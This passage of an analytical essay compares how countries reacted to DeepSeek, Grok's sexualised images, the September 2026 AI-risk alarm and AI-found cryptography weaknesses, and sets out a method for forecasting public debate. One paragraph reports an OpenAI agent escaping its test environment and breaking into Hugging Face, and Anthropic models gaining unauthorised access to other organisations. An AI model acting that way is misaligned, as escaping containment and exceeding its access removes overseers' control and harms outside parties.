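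DeepSeek also shows why the same product may threaten some countries more than others. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Australia had already kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G networks. The same app from a Californian company would probably have worried both governments less. India had its own disputes with China, but DeepSeek let anyone download the model, so an Indian minister could propose using it without sending Indians' data abroad.

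### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs to make women, and sometimes children, appear nearly undressed. Grok posted many of the results publicly.

| Place | Reaction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| India | Ministry gave X 72 hours to act and report back | 2 January 2026 |
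| France | Prosecutors extended an existing criminal inquiry into X | Early January |
| Indonesia | Government blocked Grok | 10 January to 1 February |
| Malaysia | Regulator blocked Grok | 11 to 23 January |
| Britain | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a formal investigation | 12 January |
| United States | California's attorney general opened an investigation; no national block | 14 January |
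| Philippines | Government blocked Grok | Mid-January, for about a week |
| European Union | European Commission opened formal proceedings | 26 January |

Governments acted much faster over Grok's images than they had over ChatGPT. The harm was easy to see because the images were public and showed identifiable people, most of whom had never chosen to use Grok. These victims could see what had happened to them, as could the people who received Robodebt's letters. The Garante's complaint about ChatGPT concerned the legal basis for collecting data, a less visible problem that harmed no particular person.

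All three countries that blocked Grok are in Southeast Asia, but this is weak evidence that people there were angrier. Indonesia and Malaysia have strict laws on pornography and officials who can order internet providers to block a service within days. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has to investigate before it can ask a court for anything similar. Ranking countries' reactions by blocks would put Indonesia above Britain, even though the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, condemned the images and said all options were on the table, and newspapers and members of parliament argued about the images for weeks.

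On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, so officials who reacted after that were judging a different product. The fairest comparison is between reactions from the first two weeks of January, which excludes the European Commission and probably the Philippines.

Two days before California opened its investigation, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok into its networks. Most other governments appear to have neither blocked Grok nor opened an inquiry, but news outlets listed only those that acted. The same gap in coverage made it hard to find countries where World's iris scans drew little reaction.

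This time, Italy's Garante issued a warning about Grok but did not order a block, perhaps because X has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish authority had to lead. Across the three episodes, no country was consistently the strictest. Italy was strictest on data protection and Indonesia on sexual images, and each had an institution with the power to act on that kind of harm and a habit of doing so.

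### The alarm of September 2026

In September 2026, people in many countries argued about AI even though there was no new product to debate. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. An outside critic could not have had the same effect, because a company can dismiss a critic more easily than its own head of alignment science.

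The worry spread quickly in the United States. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026), published on 12 September, describes how fears about the end of civilisation and about cyberattacks reached offices and dinner tables. Yaktu's *Les géants de l'IA veulent créer leur propre organe de supervision* (2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, also warned that AI could kill everyone and that there might not be time to prevent it. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were working on a joint body to assess the risks of advanced models.

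Journalists abroad covered the story within days, and many were sceptical. On 14 September the German public radio station Deutschlandfunk reported the warnings alongside the views of experts who thought them exaggerated, in *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026). The same day the Russian newspaper Kommersant reviewed the world's press in *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»* ("Huge teams with gigantic budgets are working on the destruction of humanity", 2026). It reported that some commentators doubted there was a problem, others thought business leaders had selfish reasons for alarming people, and commentators in China saw a new version of the cold war.

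These reactions differ more in interpretation than in attention. An American employee may hear a statement as a warning about survival, while a Chinese commentator reads the same statement as a move in a contest between states. Counting stories that mention Coxon would not distinguish the two reactions.

Competing news may have reduced the German coverage, but it did not prevent it. Deutschlandfunk and the newspaper taz, which published Drosdowski's *Welle der KI-Furcht* (2026) on the "wave of AI fear", both covered the subject between the Saxony-Anhalt state election on 6 September and the Berlin election scheduled for 20 September.

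### Measuring the alarm outside the United States and Britain

Nobody seems to have published a week-by-week comparison of coverage of the September alarm in several countries. The closest figure comes from Yaktu, which says its French digest drew on 150 items from 66 outlets. That is plenty of coverage, but without figures for an ordinary week or for another country, it does not show how unusual the French interest was.

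Search data can also mislead when a term is popular in only one country. *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reports that American searches for "super intelligence" tripled while the rest of the world ignored the phrase. But President Trump had started using "super intelligence" as his name for AI, so the figures may mostly track an American political slogan, which Germans who were afraid of AI had no reason to search for.

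Even with well-translated search terms, Google Trends gives only relative figures. When a researcher looks up one country at a time, it sets that country's busiest moment to 100. A rise from 20 to 60 in Norway and one from 5 to 15 in Kenya would both be threefold, and neither would show how many people had searched. The tool is also of little use in China, where Google's search engine is blocked.

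Parliamentary records are better, and Germany's are the clearest:

- On 25 September the Bundestag held a topical debate on regulating AI at the request of the Greens, and speakers from several parties thanked them for it, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). The news agency dpa-AFX's report, also titled *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026), adds that members of several parties wanted more safety and less dependence on foreign AI.
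- On 20 October the parliament's news service reported a written question from the far-right AfD about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can quickly find weaknesses in software (Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026)).
- On 13 November members had 30 minutes for the first debate on a Green motion to limit the risks of powerful AI systems, as Hausding (2026) describes in *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*.

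This, together with the press coverage, would pass the test for sustained debate, including its requirement of three separate months. The October question may not count, because it concerned software security rather than extinction. If it does not, a researcher would need to find October news stories about the warnings, which probably exist. The test was also written for deployments, but Germans were partly debating systems that no one had built yet.

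Germany may simply be easier to study than most countries, since its parliament publishes summaries of its business.

### Domestic events, company announcements and foreign news

Newspapers can write about AI in response to an event at home, a company announcement, or foreign coverage. In September the initial trigger was nearly always foreign. The article in the Hindustan Times was about Americans. When leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on 21 September, The Jakarta Post ran a report from the French news agency AFP, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

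Linehan (2026) complained in his Irish Times column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that media coverage left readers without enough answers. The newspaper tagged the column with four AI companies, three American and one Chinese, and two American political figures, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. It tagged nobody Irish, although Ireland's prime minister had signed the leaders' call the day before. The tags fit the impression that Irish readers were following a mainly American argument, though tags are a crude guide to an article.

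Norwegian readers had their own reason to take an interest, because their prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had started the call together with Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The public broadcaster NRK reported it as Støre's initiative (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). Media scholars call it domestication when foreign news becomes national news because a local politician, company or victim has a part in it.

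One could look for the effect of domestic causes by comparing news coverage across countries. Suppose, as an invented example, that a Norwegian newspaper ran 10 stories on AI risk in the week before Coxon resigned, 30 in the week after and 60 in the week of Støre's initiative, while an Indonesian newspaper ran 2, 6 and 6. Coverage tripled in both countries after the American news, but it rose again only in Norway. A domestic cause might explain that second rise.

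The United Nations calendar would complicate such a count. On 16 September, AFP already expected AI to dominate the coming week of meetings between world leaders (*Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, Digital Journal, 2026). Editors everywhere therefore had a scheduled reason to return to the subject, and a peak around 21 September could be due more to the meetings than to Coxon.

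Advocacy also crossed borders. More than 60 organisations and experts called for a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Such a campaign can reach journalists in a country without its own AI safety group, so national counts of these groups are less useful here than they were for welfare systems.

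Company announcements are hard to separate from foreign news, because nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. The company behind the Grok images was also foreign to most countries, but its users and the women in the photographs lived in many of them, so journalists in Jakarta or London could interview local victims. This may partly explain why governments responded to the Grok images within days with orders and investigations, but responded to the extinction warnings mostly with declarations.

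### What people tell pollsters

The polling company Ipsos covers roughly 30 countries in its regular AI Monitor. People in much of Asia have tended to be more excited about AI, and people in English-speaking countries more nervous. Ipsos asks about the two feelings separately, so a person can report both. It warns that its online samples in countries such as India and Indonesia are more urban and better educated than the population, which may make those countries look more excited about AI than they are.

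American surveys fit this pattern. The Pew Research Center has found that more Americans are concerned than excited about AI.

The fear had become more specific by the autumn of 2026. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2 October 2026) reports a poll in which more than 90% of Americans also thought it very or somewhat important for the country to set up guardrails for AI.

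People can fear that something could happen without expecting it. The poll also came out after the alarm had begun, so it cannot show whether Americans paid attention to Coxon because they were already worried or became worried because of him.

Public concern about AI does not match government action very well. The countries that blocked Grok were Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, in a region that Ipsos found comparatively excited about AI. Someone can look forward to AI in general and still want officials to stop a chatbot from undressing people in images. In the United States, where most people wanted guardrails, the national government blocked none of the three chatbots.

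These pairings compare a general question with a particular decision, a weakness they share with the surveys on facial recognition. Asking people in many countries whether their government should have blocked Grok in January 2026 would be more informative, but nobody seems to have done so.

### Who signed the declarations

Official positions are easier to compare than public opinion because leaders either sign or don't sign the same text. They had two chances to sign such a text in the autumn of 2026.

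The first was the call by Støre and Stubb to control "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. The version in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is signed by the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The leaders wanted mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents, and they raised the possibility of an international institution to set standards. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of countries had reached 21 a day later.

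The second was the Paris Call, which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted on 9 November. Governments and companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and better sharing of warnings about incidents. Developers also promised to build in ways to shut down models under their control, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The agreement contains no shared limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought the agreement was too weak.

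The Paris declaration's list of signatories changed overnight. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies on 9 November and noted that the list was still open. The next morning, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added. It listed only nine companies, without the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Researchers using such a list as data should record the date they copied it.

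The table shows the signatures next to what each country had done about the three chatbots. It uses the Finnish list for September and the Dutch list for November.

| Country | Main action on the chatbots | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Suspended ChatGPT, blocked DeepSeek | No | No |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok | No | No |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok | No | No |
| South Korea | Had DeepSeek downloads suspended | No | No |
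| United States | State-level bans and investigation | No | No |
| Australia | Banned DeepSeek on official devices | Yes | No |
| Germany | Berlin authority reported DeepSeek to app stores | Yes | No |
| France | Criminal inquiry covering Grok | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Investigated Grok | No | Yes |
| Canada | Privacy commissioner investigated ChatGPT | Yes | Yes |

The countries that had taken the strongest action against a chatbot signed neither declaration. This is not very surprising, because they were responding to harm that had already happened, while the declarations mostly concern possible future harm. An official who blocks pornography may have no view on human extinction. The Garante is also independent of the Italian government and does not sign declarations.

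France's case shows why little should be read into a missing signature. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* made France's absence from the September call its headline. But Macron was discussing AI rules with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, at about that time, and the French government had asked the UN Security Council to take up the subject. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Støre recruited Carney by text message, and that Carney replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes. Some signatures may therefore reflect who was in touch with whom.

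The American absence from the Paris Call seems more deliberate. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, so his government knew about the text but did not sign it. Leaders who spoke to Zeff and colleagues considered the United States reluctant to address the risks, and Støre said he had heard its president talk only about beating China. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

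These signatures don't measure public debate. Americans were probably arguing about AI more than anyone in the autumn of 2026, but their government signed nothing. Germany is not on the November list, but its parliament debated the risks of powerful AI four days after the Paris meeting. Bahrain signed both texts, but its government leaves little room for open opposition, so its signatures reflect its rulers' decisions and are almost no evidence of what Bahrainis think.

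## Forecasting a country's reaction to an advanced AI system

If the causes tested so far are real, they should help predict the next debate as well as explain past ones. Forecasting is the stricter test because a researcher who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a cause that fits it.

### From a vague question to a probability

A usable forecasting question specifies the country, the system, the deadline and the rule for deciding the answer. A forecast that "Germans will object to the next powerful model" is too vague to check. The rule for sustained debate allows twelve months, but a forecaster can shorten that to about 90 days and still require argument in three calendar months.

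A forecast with a short deadline can be checked sooner, but it misses slow kinds of opposition. Among the cases that Johnson and colleagues collected, an Oregon agency decided to drop a child welfare screening tool two weeks after the Associated Press wrote about it, while court cases took years. A 90-day forecast therefore mostly covers the reactions of journalists and politicians.

The next step is to find the base rate, the share of comparable deployments that led to a debate. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI. Johnson and colleagues' cases cannot supply it because all of them were contested, and the study of 20 American communities facing risky energy projects measured movements rather than debates. The base rate is therefore a guess, and a forecaster should try a lower and a higher one to see how much the forecast changes.

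The forecaster then adjusts the base rate for each cause, which is easiest with odds. A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose victims could see the harm in 60% of the cases that led to debate and in 20% of the quiet ones. Visible harm is three times as common among the debated cases, so a new case with visible harm has odds of 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. Causes that usually occur together need a single adjustment. Countries with a free press also tend to have active advocacy groups and independent courts, so three adjustments would count the same openness three times.

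Finally, the forecaster writes down what would count against the forecast. One outcome cannot refute a 60% forecast, but it can undermine the reasons for it. Suppose a forecaster expects a debate because parliament has scheduled a hearing. If the debate starts and ends before the hearing, the forecaster was right to expect a debate but wrong about its cause.

### Why many rules fit the same cases

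The six candidate causes are media, advocacy, timing, blocking power, discovery, and attitudes and harm. Treating each as a yes-or-no condition gives 64 possible combinations. Qualitative comparative analysis, a method the American sociologist Charles Ragin developed in the 1980s, lists such combinations in a truth table. Each row is one combination, for which the researcher records the matching cases and their outcomes.

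All the cases below come from countries with an independent press and with a court, regulator or parliament that could stop the system. The table shows only the other four conditions.

| Public knew of the system | Victims could see the harm | Organised group had taken it up | Recent scandal at home over a similar system | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | SyRI, 2013; Swedish fraud scores, 2018 | Silence in both |
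| Yes | No | No | No | Swedish fraud scores, late 2024 | Debate |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | SyRI, 2019 | Debate |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Scottish exam grades, August 2020 | Debate |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Robodebt, early 2017 | Debate |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Dutch IP tracking, 2023; Swedish IP checks, 2025 | Debate in the Netherlands, silence in Sweden |

Some of these answers are judgement calls. For example, another researcher might count Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that had worked on the Swedish fraud scores for three years, as an organised group.

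The eight cases fill six of the 64 rows. All 32 rows for countries without an independent press are empty, so the table does not help forecast what would happen there.

The Dutch and Swedish IP checks fall in the same row of the table but had opposite results, which researchers call a contradiction. They usually resolve one by adding a condition that separates the two cases, such as the Dutch agency's use of secret cookies. But a seventh condition doubles the table to 128 rows without adding any cases.

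Two rules each fit seven of the eight cases but can give opposite forecasts. The first rule, that debate follows whenever the public knows about a system, fails only for the Swedish IP checks. The second adds the requirement that there has been no recent scandal, and fails only for the Dutch IP tracking. If journalists reveal a system soon after a scandal, the first rule predicts debate and the second predicts silence.

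Adding more cases would narrow the possible rules only slowly. A dozen cases fill at most 12 of the 64 rows and leave at least 52 empty. A complete rule has to predict debate or silence for every row, so at least 2 to the power of 52 rules (about 4.5 quadrillion) would agree with all twelve cases. Most of those rules are absurd, but a researcher cannot tell which from the cases alone. The researcher also needs evidence of how a cause works, such as the ministers' messages about Robodebt.

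### How advanced AI differs from welfare and police systems

Johnson and colleagues warn that their account of how algorithms fall may not fit recent multi-purpose AI. Forecasts based on the earlier cases may therefore be wrong.

Silence is more likely when victims are hard to identify, as they may be with an advanced AI system. An Australian with a false debt had a letter to show a reporter. If a criminal read hospital records by exploiting a weakness that an AI model had found, the patients might never find out, and would be even less likely to learn which model was involved. Harms like Grok's sexualised images are the exception, because their victims can be identified.

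Debate is also less likely while a system is secret, and companies may use their strongest models internally for months before the public hears of them. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, oversees unreleased models in what amounts to "a secret regulatory regime".

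Secrecy may delay a debate without preventing it, because a model can cause trouble outside the company that is testing it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later warned that its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). By September, senators from both parties were demanding information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

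The company behind the system is often foreign, which can encourage or discourage debate. Politicians can attack a foreign company without endangering many local jobs, but they may also be able to pass difficult questions to another government. Britain learned through classified channels about the weaknesses in encryption that American AI companies had found. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that when journalists asked who had found them and why the details were secret, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said those questions were "for NSA". A foreign developer probably makes debate more likely when the harm is local, as with Grok, and less likely when the secrets are held abroad.

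AI developers also issue many of the warnings about their own systems, whereas the department behind Robodebt defended its method for years. These warnings help people discover problems sooner, which makes debate more likely. But the developers decide how much to reveal, and a company that admits a danger and proposes a remedy leaves its critics less to dispute.

A company may settle complaints about an AI system in private. Johnson and colleagues describe a Zoom user whose tweet about virtual backgrounds working badly for people with darker skin went viral. Zoom invited him to a call, and he came away reassured, but the public never learned what the company had promised. Among their cases, complaints settled privately were much less likely to lead to a solution or to the end of the system. Talks between AI companies and security agencies could have a similar effect.

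### Whether host countries are quieter

A country that hosts AI developers, or hopes to attract their investment, has something to lose from a public argument. Crenson's study of Gary, where people kept quiet about smoke from the steelworks the city depended on, suggests that host countries will be quieter than others about the same system.

AI provokes debate in the United States, even though most of the leading developers are based there. Most Americans said in 2026 polls that they feared AI, and the September alarm began there. In November, 26 members of the House of Representatives, including seven Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety, although Smalley describes the White House as firmly opposed to regulating AI.

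By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

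The simple version of the host-country prediction is therefore wrong. It may still hold for small countries, where one company's investment can matter as much as U.S. Steel did in Gary. The United States is more like East Chicago, which had several steel firms, because several AI companies compete there and they employ a small share of Americans.

The prediction may also be more accurate for governments than for the public. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the Trump administration and the AI companies issued coordinated statements in December 2026 to calm fears about encryption, and the White House shared the companies' statement on X.

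Hosting developers also gives a country more power over them. Congress, unlike Norway's parliament, can order OpenAI to change how it tests models. American campaigners can therefore achieve more, which may outweigh any fear of losing investment.

Ireland, where X and several other American technology companies have their European headquarters, gives mixed evidence. Its data protection commissioner warned against rushing to ban ChatGPT, which fits the prediction, but its prime minister signed the September call to control the most advanced models.

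A fairer test would rank countries with a free press by how much of their investment or tax revenue came from AI companies in the year before an announcement. If the prediction is right, sustained debate should be rarer or slower in the countries at the top of the list.

### A worked example: the cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography scrambles information using math problems that are extremely hard to solve without a key. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) explains that online banking, private messages and hospital records depend on it.

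The companies said in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms.

The announcement followed a confusing week. On 30 November Anthropic described a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Two days later the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that the AI companies' discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Bitcoin's price plunged, and a US official told Caputo and colleagues that bank accounts were not being drained.

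The United Arab Emirates (UAE) makes a useful contrast because it also wants AI investment but tolerates little public criticism of its government. On 3 December, *UAE unveils long-term digital protection and plans amid global encryption concerns* (Combs and Cranny, 2026) reported a new Abu Dhabi programme to identify possible upgrades. Computer Weekly's *UAE launches national cryptography discovery platform to accelerate post-quantum security transition* (2026) reported that the country's Cyber Security Council had launched a platform earlier in the year to find out what encryption the country's critical infrastructure uses. Emiratis could therefore read about the danger mainly as a problem their government was already handling.

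The question for each country is whether a sustained debate about the discoveries will take place by the end of 5 March 2027, 90 days after the announcement. The earlier rule for sustained debate applies, except that the three months of argument must fall between December and March. The rule is applied here to a disclosure rather than a deployment, because the companies were only testing the models.

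The argument must also be about the discoveries or the models that made them, such as whether companies should build such models or whether the government should have kept the details secret. Advice on updating software does not count, nor does news about bitcoin or Anthropic's research of 30 November. Whitehouse told journalists that Anthropic's research was "not in the same ballpark" as the new discovery, but a search for "Anthropic" and "encryption" would find stories about both, so somebody has to read the articles to tell them apart.

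**Every number in this table is invented for illustration.**

| Step | United States | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds, from a base rate of 20% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Press, advocacy groups and blocking power together | × 4 | × 0.2 |
| Timing | × 1.5 | × 1 |
| Discovery | × 2 | × 2 |
| Visible harm | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Final odds | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance of sustained debate | 60% | About 5% |

The timing adjustment reflects several dates within the 90 days. The White House has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Democrats take control of Congress in January, which lets the president's opponents call hearings. But members of Congress are busy with a scandal over whether Nvidia's chips reached China, so the adjustment is small. Discovery doubles the odds in both countries because the American and British governments have confirmed the weaknesses, so critics don't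 have to prove they exist. The lack of identifiable victims halves the odds.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. With the same adjustments, a base rate of 10% would give the United States a 40% chance of debate, and a base rate of 30% would give it 72%.

The forecaster should also record what would count against the reasoning. If Emirati newspapers published both critics and defenders of the companies for three months, the forecast would have exaggerated the effect of restrictions on speech. If Americans dropped the subject by January despite new hearings on AI, the lack of victims would probably matter more than the forecast assumed. Silence in the UAE would not confirm the host-country prediction, because limits on criticism could explain it equally well.

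New information can justify revising a forecast. On 6 December Constantin reported that the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power. A forecaster might then raise the American figure from 60% to 65%, but should keep the original on record and score both.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures how far a forecast probability was from what happened. In its common form, it is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

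| Result by 5 March 2027 | Score for the United States (60%) | Score for the UAE (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained debate | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 |
| No sustained debate | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |

If Americans have a debate and Emiratis do not, the adjusted forecasts average a score of about 0.08. Forecasting the base rate of 20% for both countries would average 0.34, so the adjustments would have helped. If neither country has a debate, the adjusted forecasts average about 0.18 and the base rate scores 0.04, so the adjustments would have made the forecast worse.

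A forecaster can get a good average score without understanding why debates start, for example by forecasting 5% for fifty countries where debate is very unlikely. Forecasters should therefore compare their scores with what they would have scored by forecasting the base rate on the same questions, and check whether about six in ten of their 60% forecasts come true.

Testing a method for forecasting countries' reactions takes many forecasts about different events. Countries copy one another's reactions, as the British exam reversals showed, so thirty forecasts about ten announcements would be a better test than thirty about a single announcement.
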